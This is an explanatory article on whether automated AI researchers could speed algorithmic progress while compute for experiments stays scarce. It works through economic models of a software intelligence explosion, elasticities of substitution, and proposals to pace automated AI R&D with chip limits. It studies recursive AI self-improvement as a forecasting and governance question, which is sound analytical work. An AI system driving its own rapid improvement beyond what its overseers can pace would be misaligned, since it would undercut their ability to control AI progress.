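# Can AI researchers make up for scarce computing power? Compute bottlenecks on experiments and the pace of algorithmic progress

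## What the dispute is about: researchers, experiments and computing power

AI systems improve partly because companies train them on more chips and partly because researchers find ways to get more out of each chip through software. These software improvements are called algorithmic progress. They include better network designs, training methods and data, and researchers measure them by how much less computing power ("compute") a developer needs to reach the same capability. When algorithmic progress doubles algorithmic efficiency, a given capability takes half the training compute.

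*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving roughly every nine months. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, though, and the paper notes that a fuller measure would account for what models can do in practice and for gains that differ with scale.

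Until recently, people did nearly all of this research. AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI systems took over that part too, the supply of research labor (thinking, coding and analysis, whether by people or AI) could multiply quickly, because a company can copy software, though not chips. The dispute is over what would happen to algorithmic progress if research labor became abundant while the computing power for testing ideas stayed scarce.

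### One idea, from proposal to adoption

Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers as it learns, would let models learn as much with fewer calculations. Forming this idea takes reading, argument and some algebra, and writing the code takes a few more days. The work up to this point uses labor but almost no compute.

Then the team trains forty small models, half with the old rule and half with the new one, each using a ten-thousandth of the compute of a full-scale run. While the chips run, the researchers mostly wait and watch for crashes. When the results arrive, they have to work out whether the gain is real or the new rule just happened to get better settings. Quite often, they then have to go back to the code.

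If the gain holds up, the team repeats the test at several larger sizes and extrapolates from the results to estimate the gain at full size. The estimate may be wrong, because some changes that help small models do little for big ones. So before using the new optimizer in its next flagship model, the company runs a larger confirming test, say one run with the change and one without, each at 2% of full scale. In this example, the two runs use ten times as much compute as all forty small runs together, but they require very little thought. If the test succeeds, the company adds the optimizer to the recipe for its next model, and algorithmic efficiency rises slightly.

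*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the labor in this cycle between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide who gets compute. Engineers write the code, keep runs from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. AI systems could in principle do all of this work, but thinking a hundred times faster does not make the confirming run finish any sooner. Faster thinking saves compute only if it leads to fewer, smaller or better-chosen tests, and people disagree about how far it can do that.

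### Three uses of compute

People in this debate sometimes misunderstand each other because "compute" can mean several things. Experiment compute goes into tests like those above. Training compute goes into the models that a company keeps or releases. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers or do research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that most discussions mean training compute. Its own model covers the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiment bottlenecks. All these uses share one stock of chips, so a company that starts up another thousand AI researchers without buying hardware takes the chips from something else, possibly from the experiments that the new researchers would run.

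Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power. The best-known estimate is *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (October 2025), by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. It is based on press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. The accounts spread the research compute cost over several years, so the estimate converts it to $2 billion for 2024. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so the estimate combines them into $5 billion of compute for research and development (R&D). The final training runs, which directly produced released models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, came to only about $500 million, so roughly 90% of the R&D compute went to other uses.

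The investor documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections, and the cost of the biggest run is a rough guess. You's estimate for GPT-4.5 used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even with all three at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total, so the broad finding doesn't depend on the exact figures.

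This is not unique to OpenAI. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those disclosures with estimates for the models the companies had released.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
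|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder includes more than experiment compute, since it also paid for synthetic training data and for models that were never released. The figures also measure spending, not calculations. Chips on research jobs sit idle between tests or after a failed job more often than chips on a final training run, so experiments get a smaller share of the calculations than of the money. Resolving the dispute requires a figure for experiment compute alone, but Cunningham and colleagues list the split of R&D spending among staff, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns in the field.

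The figures show that companies spend far more on finding out what works than on the finished product, which counts against the view that experiments are a minor input. They don't settle whether thinking could replace experiments, because a company would also spend this way if chips were simply a cheaper way to learn than hiring more researchers. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such replacement. A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works and skip many of the tests, so it should devote a larger share of its spending to final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if its video models are excluded from the final runs. Three companies are too few to conclude much more.

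### The case that research could feed on itself

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress could become explosive once AI systems can do everything that AI researchers do. A company could then run vastly more of these systems than it employs people. A summary by GovAI, an AI governance research organization, compares thousands of frontier researchers today with the equivalent of millions after automation. The AI systems would improve AI software, and the better software would provide more capable AI researchers, or more of them on the same chips, which would improve the software further. Eth and Davidson think this loop could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months on a fixed amount of computing power, because it doesn't have to wait for new chips to be manufactured. They call this outcome a software intelligence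 explosion.

Ideas get harder to find, which works against the loop. Researchers pick the easy improvements first. The remaining ones are more obscure or bring smaller gains, and smaller gains take more test runs to tell apart from chance. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2020 work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others on industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

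Returns to research, which economists write as *r*, measure how the two forces balance. They are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years on a field and returns are exactly one. The next doubling of efficiency takes another 1,000 researcher-years, and the one after that takes 2,000. But if doubled efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, both doublings take equally long and progress is steady. With returns of two, the second doubling needs only about 1.4 times as much work as the first, so twice as many researchers finish it sooner. If returns are one half, it needs four times as much work and takes twice as long, so progress slows.

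Eth and Davidson compared the pace of software improvement with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that returns are probably above one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also think that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but they warn that the data are limited and the models stylized. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) disagrees in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

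Measuring effort by counting researchers leaves out the chips they had to work with, which increased every year, and this omission leads to the opposing argument. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's stock rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million two years later. If some of the past progress came from the extra testing, then thinking alone, which is what automation would multiply, has lower returns than it seems to.

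### The case that experiments would soon limit it

Suppose that the ideas that matter for the best models can be shown to work only in near-frontier experiments, which are run at a scale close to that of the largest current models. If each experiment takes 2% of the chip time that a company can spare for research in a year, the company can run fifty a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. Better researchers would help by choosing those fifty more wisely, but after a while the supply of chip time would limit the pace of progress.

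Eth and Davidson accept that limited experiments would slow progress, but argue that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments more efficient too, so the same chips could run more and more of them. This argument works for experiments at a fixed level of capability, since training a model as good as last year's best takes less compute this year, and so does any experiment on it. The argument is much weaker if researchers must always test near the frontier, because the company uses its efficiency gains to build a better model with the same chips, and the experiments must then use more capable models too.

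Much of the dispute depends on how well small experiments predict large results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write that compute may remain a binding constraint if progress depends on frontier-scale experiments, but is less of one if researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They say that, on the limited data available, a software-driven intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, and that it is unclear whether they do.

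Economists would describe this as a disagreement about substitution. In a bakery, bakers and mixers are substitutes, because extra bakers can knead dough by hand if the mixer breaks. Bakers and ovens are complements, so with only one oven, the tenth baker adds little bread and the hundredth adds none. A clever baker can get more bread from the oven by fitting more loaves on each shelf and burning fewer of them, but the oven's size still limits the total.

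The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. At zero, one cannot replace the other at all. Below one, the inputs are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed raises output only up to a ceiling. At exactly one, there is no ceiling, and each doubling of one input raises output by the same percentage. Above one, the inputs are substitutes, and again there is no ceiling. The usual formula is the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function. Those who expect an explosion in AI progress need research labor and experiment compute to be substitutes, or at least need the ceiling to be very far off.

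That last possibility makes the dispute hard to settle by observing AI progress. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants could fit almost any observation to the view they already held. If no bottleneck has appeared, there may not be one, or it may not have started to slow progress yet.

### Why the answer matters

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). GovAI recommends preparing for a speed limit on capabilities growth, and for international agreements to pace progress if the need arises. Chips are the obvious thing to control because they are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas a better algorithm can be sent by email. A cap on chips would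 limit the compute used in training runs. Whether it would also limit software progress once AI systems do the research depends on how far their labor can replace experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, assuming that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. Halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in task length. When the model includes human researchers as a second input, growth in task length still falls by about 45%. But that result assumes that the human workforce grows at roughly its usual pace and that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is exactly one. With millions of AI researchers and an elasticity above one, software progress could keep accelerating despite a cap on chips, and a government that relied on the cap would overestimate how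 much time it had. If the elasticity were well below one, the cap would slow both hardware and software.

The same question could arise without any policy. OpenAI's computing power has lately grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's total, and Epoch AI expects that the leading companies could run out of room to grow this fast within a few years. To keep up the pace after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base already near $1 trillion.

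## Theory: how much extra researchers can achieve when computing power is fixed

Economists use two formulas to estimate how much faster algorithms would improve if the number of AI researchers multiplied while the number of chips stayed fixed. The first combines labor and compute into a single quantity, research effort, and the second converts research effort into algorithmic progress.

### How labor and compute combine

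The CES function for research effort is

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is research labor, and F is the research effort they produce together. The elasticity of substitution, σ, enters through the exponent ρ, which is negative when σ is below one and positive when σ is above one. At σ = 1 the exponent is zero and the formula breaks down, but as σ approaches one it turns into the Cobb-Douglas function:

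F(K, L) = K^γ · L^(1 − γ)

The weight γ lies between zero and one and is easiest to interpret when K and L are measured as multiples of today's amounts, so that K, L and F all equal one today. Then γ = 0.45 means that 1% more experiment compute would currently add 0.45% to research effort, and 1% more labor would add 0.55%. If a company always spends its next dollar where it helps most, γ is also compute's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this link because budgets are easier to observe than the effects of extra chips.

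### The ceiling on research effort

Now keep compute at today's level, so K = 1, and let labor grow. Research effort becomes

F = [γ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If σ is below one, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. At ρ = −1, for example, L^ρ is simply 1/L, so a thousandfold increase in labor leaves a thousandth. Eventually the labor term vanishes and only γ^(1/ρ) remains. Because ρ is negative, this equals

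(1/γ)^(1/|ρ|)

No amount of labor can push research effort above this multiple of today's level. The table shows the ceiling for γ = 0.45 and how much labor it takes to get halfway there.

| σ | ρ | Ceiling on research effort (today = 1) | Labor needed to reach half the ceiling (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4.9 | 9 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 54 | 38,000 |

In the top row, the bottleneck is so severe that unlimited researchers would little more than double research effort. In the bottom row, labor and compute are still complements, but unlimited researchers could increase research effort up to 54-fold. So even if experiments and thinking are complements, more thinking could still help a lot.

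The ceiling at σ = 0.83 is high, but the last column shows that a company would need an enormous workforce to get near it. Multiplying labor by 100 raises effort only about 7.5 times, and multiplying it by 1,000 raises effort about 14 times.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* contains a similar calculation, in which progress tops out at about 30 times today's pace when ρ = −0.2. The formula gives almost the same ceiling, 32, if γ is 0.5. Lowering γ to 0.45 increases the ceiling to 54, because at this value of ρ the formula takes 1/γ to the fifth power. Any ceiling for mild complementarity therefore depends heavily on the weight γ, which nobody has measured well.

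### From effort to progress

Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, A, according to the second formula, which economists call the law of motion:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises, and θ is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way or repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed of progress. The ceilings in the table apply to effort, so even the 54-fold ceiling would then make progress only about seven times faster.

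The exponent φ captures how past discoveries affect the next one. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, θ · A^(φ − 1) · F^λ. If φ is below one, this rate falls as A rises and effort stays the same, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. If φ is above one, each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier.

Together the two exponents determine the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ). Here effort means F, with labor and compute combined.

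Algorithmic progress can also increase the research labor that produces it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu suppose that an AI system can do everything a human researcher does, and that running one copy takes a fixed amount of compute at today's efficiency. The number of copies that the same chips can run then rises in proportion to A, and L does too once the copies vastly outnumber the human staff. This assumes that the compute needed to train models and the compute needed to run them fall at the same rate, though a company can reduce one without the other.

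### Three conditions for an explosion

With compute fixed and labor proportional to A, efficiency eventually follows dA/dt = constant × A^m. If m is one, efficiency grows exponentially. If m is below one, the growth rate falls over time. If m is above one, the growth rate keeps rising and, in the model, A reaches infinity in finite time, which is how Whitfill and Wu define an explosion. They therefore need to know how m depends on σ.

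The first case is σ below one. Research effort cannot pass its ceiling, so F eventually becomes almost constant and only A^φ keeps growing. Then m equals φ, and an explosion requires φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu think such a φ is fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed group of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI help.

If σ is exactly one, F = K^γ · L^(1 − γ). K is fixed and L grows with A, so F^λ grows as A raised to the power (1 − γ)λ. Adding the exponents gives the condition

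φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1

If σ is above one, ρ is positive and the labor term in the CES function grows until it dwarfs the compute term. Research effort is then proportional to labor, and so to A. The condition is

φ + λ > 1

The last two conditions are easier to compare in terms of r. Subtracting φ from both sides of the Cobb-Douglas condition gives (1 − γ)λ > 1 − φ. Dividing by 1 − φ, which is positive as long as ideas get harder to find, gives (1 − γ) · r > 1. The same steps turn the condition for substitutes into r > 1, the familiar test from the argument for a software intelligence explosion. So that test assumes labor can easily replace experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas case with γ = 0.45, r must exceed about 1.8.

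The estimate of r depends heavily on which inputs count as effort. Suppose that, over a period of steady growth, a company doubles its researchers, quadruples its experiment compute and quadruples its algorithmic efficiency. If only researchers count, one doubling of effort brought two doublings of efficiency, so r appears to be 2 and an explosion seems likely. If compute counts too, under the Cobb-Douglas function with γ = 0.45, combined effort doubled 1.45 times (0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 1). That makes r about 1.4 and (1 − γ) · r about 0.76, which implies that progress would slow down after a compute freeze.

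### Counting experiments instead of chips

So far K has been an amount of computing power. But if ideas only prove themselves near the frontier, what matters is how many tests of that size a company can afford, and each test gets more expensive as the flagship models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore offer a second version of their model, which replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments:

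E = x · (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. It is 1 if they must test at full size and 1,000 if runs a thousandth of the size are just as informative.

Better algorithms do not raise E. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and trains its flagship with 10, so with x at 1 it can run ten full-size experiments. Then its algorithms become twice as efficient. The 100 units can now do what previously took 200, but the company also uses the better algorithms to train a flagship that would previously have taken 20 units. A full-size experiment still takes 10 units, so the company can still run ten.

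The effect of a freeze depends on which compute stops growing. If research compute stays fixed while training runs get bigger, E shrinks. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that pace, a company with fifty near-frontier experiments would have about two after two years. If training compute is frozen too, E stays constant. The model then has one fixed input and one growing input, like the first version, and the same three conditions apply with E in place of K.

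The two versions differ in what a total freeze would take away. In the first, past progress came partly from a growing K, and a freeze removes that source. In the second, if research compute and training compute have grown roughly in step, E has hardly changed for years and algorithms improved anyway, so a freeze would leave researchers with as many near-frontier experiments as before. If labor cannot replace experiments at all and E never grew, then research effort never grew either, and steady exponential progress is possible only if φ is almost exactly one. Progress after the freeze would then continue at about its old pace. But a φ of one would also mean that ideas do not get harder to find, which is hard to believe, so more likely either E did grow or growth in labor raised research effort.

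A company could also raise E during a freeze by training a smaller flagship model. If it devotes 90% of its R&D compute to research and 10% to the final training run, its research compute equals nine final runs. Halving the final run and giving the freed compute to research raises that ratio to nineteen. The product would be weaker, at least until better algorithms make up the difference.

The other way around the compute limit is to increase x. Whitfill and Wu point out that if x is fixed, its size has no effect on the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating, E can grow without any new chips. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency (A) raised x by about 41%, a factor of √2. With σ below one, the scarcer input limits research effort, so effort would grow as the square root of A, and the condition for an explosion would be φ + 0.5λ >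 1, or r above 2. x could keep growing this way for a while, but not forever, because a model can be too small to show an effect at all.

Fixed training compute creates a separate difficulty, because some algorithms only help in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until T grows. They also suggest that the real situation may be less bleak, because companies may have found mostly large-scale algorithms only because they were scaling up. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would look for methods that get more from small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

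### Accelerations that start and then fade

Whitfill and Wu's conditions describe where progress ends up after labor has grown enormously, but not what happens along the way. The approach of Cunningham and colleagues is more useful for studying that intermediate period because it does not require a formula for research effort.

One model represents AI research as a network of arrows. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency affects further progress along two routes. One is direct, since past discoveries make new ones harder or easier to find. The other runs through AI capabilities, since better algorithms make better AI systems, which then do more of the research. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of the routes add up to more than one, progress accelerates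 on its own.

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4, 1% more efficiency raises capabilities by 1.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up progress by 0.5%. The total is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.15, which is above the threshold of 1, so progress accelerates. Experiment compute is not part of either term, but if it runs short, more capable AI systems contribute less to progress. If this lowered the 0.5 to 0.3, the total would drop to 0.85 and progress would stop accelerating. The paper's rough calibration puts the total below 1 today, but rising.

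The same reasoning applies to the CES function. Let s be the percentage by which effort rises when labor rises by 1%. It starts at 1 − γ. As labor grows, s stays constant if σ = 1, rises toward one if σ > 1, and falls toward zero if σ < 1. Progress accelerates at any given moment if s · r > 1, and Whitfill and Wu's conditions are the long-run version of this condition.

Suppose γ = 0.45, returns are 2.5, and AI systems have just taken over all the research. Progress accelerates as long as s is above 0.4. If σ is 0.5, s falls below that before labor has doubled, but if σ is 0.83, s stays above it until labor has grown about 21-fold. Labor grows in proportion to A here, so algorithms would become 21 times more efficient before the growth rate peaked. That would take almost three years at a normal pace of threefold a year, which Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration. This is not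 an explosion by Whitfill and Wu's definition, but the difference might not matter much to people living through it.

Scarce compute is only one reason an acceleration might fade. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a training process with two parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the compute, cutting one part's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, low-level code that already reaches 50% of a chip's possible speed can become at most twice as fast.

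### Other loops and other bottlenecks

Two further papers from 2026 extend the theory in opposite directions, one by adding feedback loops and the other by adding a bottleneck.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors, such as software and hardware, in which discoveries in one sector help research in others. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. In the model, growth explodes if the research and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even when no single loop is.

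An example with two sectors shows how this can happen. Suppose a 1% advance in either sector speeds up further progress in that sector by 0.5% and in the other by 0.6%. Neither sector would accelerate alone, since 0.5 is below one. But when both advance by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so both accelerate. For larger networks, the test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these elasticities is above one, as 1.1 is here.

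In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity (growth without limit in finite time) within six years. The simulation doesn't hold compute fixed. Much of the extra output in such an economy would buy chips, and better hardware research would improve them. Fixing compute removes both effects, leaving only the feedback loop in software. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough, but this offers little reassurance when the scarce input is chips rather than workers.

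*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats human labor as the bottleneck. It models research as many complementary tasks, where AI can do a growing share, α, and people do the rest. However cheap AI labor becomes, research output cannot exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where L is the number of human researchers and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. At the paper's baseline σ of 0.61, automating half the tasks can increase research output at most about sixfold. Automating 90% raises the limit to nearly 370-fold, because all the researchers can work on the remaining tenth.

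For an explosion, then, the supply of AI labor from a given stock of chips and the human ceiling must both more than double with each doubling of cumulative research. Progress is limited by whichever grows more slowly. If the human ceiling lags, people become the limiting factor, and if AI labor lags, the company has to spread the same AI labor more thinly over more tasks.

Both conditions hold in 49% of the paper's simulations. The model leaves out experiment compute, as the paper notes, so that figure assumes experiments never run short. Adding a fixed stock of experiment compute as another complement would lower the figure, perhaps by a lot. The σ of 0.61 describes a different pair of inputs, so it can't be used to judge how far labor can replace experiments.

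### Experiments also take time

All the explosions above rely on continuous feedback, in which each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to design a change, test it and train a new model before it benefits. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that the course of an explosion depends heavily on it.

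Ord borrows a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and each doubling halves the time needed for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many. This requires the time per round of research to shrink toward zero fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on add up without limit, so infinitely many of them can't fit into a finite time. If rounds have any minimum length above zero, a true singularity is impossible no matter how much each round achieves.

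Experiments impose such a minimum, since a training run takes a certain time on given chips. If the doublings in Solomonoff's example never took less than a month, there would be no singularity, but speed would still increase about 4,000-fold a year. Ord concludes that a singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, but that growth can be faster than exponential without one. A shortage of experiment compute differs from a minimum time because it also limits how much each round can achieve.

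In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI (2026) questions another part of the law of motion, the assumption that λ is constant. If it is, doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same percentage, so a field with enough researchers could advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Research effort therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the methods for dividing up and recombining their work. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one such method.

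If these methods improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard conditions for an explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology does, the explosion arrives later. If they only keep pace with ordinary growth, automation raises the growth rate once but does not cause lasting acceleration. Trammell notes that more chips would not remove this limit. A company could run more series of experiments at once, but each series would take as long as before unless the chips got faster. So a company might overcome its shortage of compute and soon reach this other limit.

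### What a constant elasticity assumes

When σ is constant, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use about σ% more compute per researcher, whether they start with a thousand chips per researcher or a thousand researchers per chip. Economists like to assume a constant σ because they then have only one number to estimate. There is no particular reason why the assumption should hold for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu list it among the limitations of their work.

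The evidence also covers the wrong range of chips per researcher. This ratio has been rising. Staff at leading companies has lately grown two- to threefold a year, or four- to ninefold over two years, according to figures in Cunningham and colleagues, while OpenAI's stock of chips grew about seventeenfold in two years. Automating research with fixed compute would lower the ratio, possibly by a factor of thousands, to a level at which no AI company has ever operated.

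A value of σ measured over one range of labor can be badly wrong outside that range. Suppose σ is 2 until labor has grown tenfold, because extra researchers can catch bugs, cancel hopeless runs early and choose better tests. After that, they run out of ways to save compute and σ drops to zero. With γ at 0.45, research effort rises to about 4.8 times today's level and stops there. Anyone who measured σ within the first tenfold would have found that labor and compute were strong substitutes and, if r was above one, predicted an explosion. σ could also turn out higher than it looks over a few months, because researchers with a few years to adapt might redesign their whole field around small experiments.

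An estimated ceiling is also reliable only if γ and σ are measured at the point where the calculation starts. If a company had today's chips but only one rather slow researcher, and its economists assumed σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.45, they would conclude that unlimited staff could only about double its progress. Real companies with the same chips progress far faster than that. The economists would be wrong because their value of γ belongs to a different mix of inputs. With so little labor, one more researcher would add far more to progress than one more chip, so γ should be close to zero.

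Finally, L counts researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. AI systems might become better researchers as well as more numerous, and a better researcher may learn from one experiment what a thousand ordinary researchers would miss in fifty. The formulas have no obvious way to include researcher quality. It could be represented as more labor, a higher x or a different σ, and these choices lead to very different forecasts.

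## Argument and expert judgement: can better thinking replace experiments?

The formulas depend on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute. When the argument over compute bottlenecks developed in early 2025, nobody had a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research, so both sides relied on figures from other industries, their knowledge of research work, and thought experiments.

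### The case from other industries

Epoch AI found some support for an explosion before becoming sceptical of one. Its researchers estimated returns to research in several kinds of software, and concluded that an explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input. But Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warned that experiments probably matter too, and that better software may do little to reduce the compute experiments need. Hardware and software had also improved at similar speeds, perhaps because faster chips let researchers try more complicated algorithms.

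Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* develops this warning into an argument. Of the software fields that Epoch AI compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. These similar rates would be an odd coincidence if progress came from thinking alone. But the number of AI researchers was also growing quickly, and Epoch AI accepts that the similarity can't show how much compute and labor complement each other.

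Epoch AI turned to the rest of the economy, where complements are common. Its main example is Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, an elasticity this low would stop a software intelligence explosion before algorithms became even ten times as efficient.

The condition for acceleration, s · r > 1, gives a similar result. Suppose AI systems have just taken over all the research, labor and compute start with equal weight, and σ is 0.7. If returns to research are below 2, progress never accelerates. If they are between 2 and about 3.7, progress accelerates at first but stops accelerating before efficiency has grown tenfold. Algorithms would keep improving after that, but at a falling rate.

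Epoch AI also points out that software libraries, and later AI coding tools, took over much of the programming in research without setting off an explosion of discoveries. This suggests that the tasks within research can't easily replace one another, but it is only indirect evidence about experiments. Epoch AI describes all of its evidence as low quality and concludes that an explosion is unlikely rather than impossible.

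Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* goes further, claiming that AI companies are short of compute for experiments but not short of researchers. The second half of that claim is hard to reconcile with the very high salaries these companies pay their best researchers.

### Why AI research might differ from manufacturing

Tom Davidson replied to Epoch AI in the April 2025 Forethought essay that calculated a ceiling of about 30 times today's pace for mild complementarity. If the manufacturing estimate held for AI research, the ceiling would be only about six times. Davidson had heard of economic estimates that would put the ceiling anywhere from 2 to 100 times, but he considers all of them a poor guide to AI research.

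One reason is that most of these estimates cover short periods, before companies have had time to reorganize around extra workers. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that such reorganization is why σ seems to be close to one in the long run. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their field in days or weeks. But they would have to learn which tests that use little compute they can trust, and the obvious way is to compare them with tests that use a lot. So the reorganization might have to wait for experiments.

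The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.7, but not to think the true figure is higher.

Davidson turns to the quality of AI labor, which a headcount leaves out, and cites a survey of eight AI researchers. They guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

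Davidson then asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today and the number of chips stayed the same. Davidson finds a speed-up of less than ten times implausible, and one of less than 30 times somewhat implausible. The most likely range for ρ would then be −0.2 to 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1. This doesn't add much to the argument, because anyone who doubts that thinking can replace experiments will also doubt that trillions of researchers would speed up progress that much. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

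The essay also contains a toy example, which Davidson says wouldn't be feasible in practice. Enough AI researchers could do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so labor could in principle replace compute entirely. But AI researchers run on chips themselves, and working through a calculation in thought takes them far more compute than running it directly. With frozen compute, this would make the shortage worse.

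### If only large runs are informative

Davidson's more practical suggestions are to run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, choose and design tests better, stop bad ones early, and look for improvements that need no expensive tests. How much would these still help the company in the earlier example, which can run fifty near-frontier experiments a year, if its researchers couldn't trust smaller ones?

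The assumption excludes smaller experiments and extrapolation. It also excludes savings from better algorithms, as long as the company uses them to train bigger models.

Choosing experiments better still helps, but only up to a limit. If five of the fifty experiments now lead to an improvement, perfect foresight would raise the number to fifty, a tenfold gain. If twenty-five already do, it would only double the number. Stopping failures early helps in a similar way. If nine in ten experiments fail, and researchers could recognize each failure after a fifth of the run, the compute once used for fifty experiments would be enough for almost 180. A company can make each of these gains only once. To go further, AI researchers would need ideas that each bring a bigger improvement, and the limit on that is much harder to guess.

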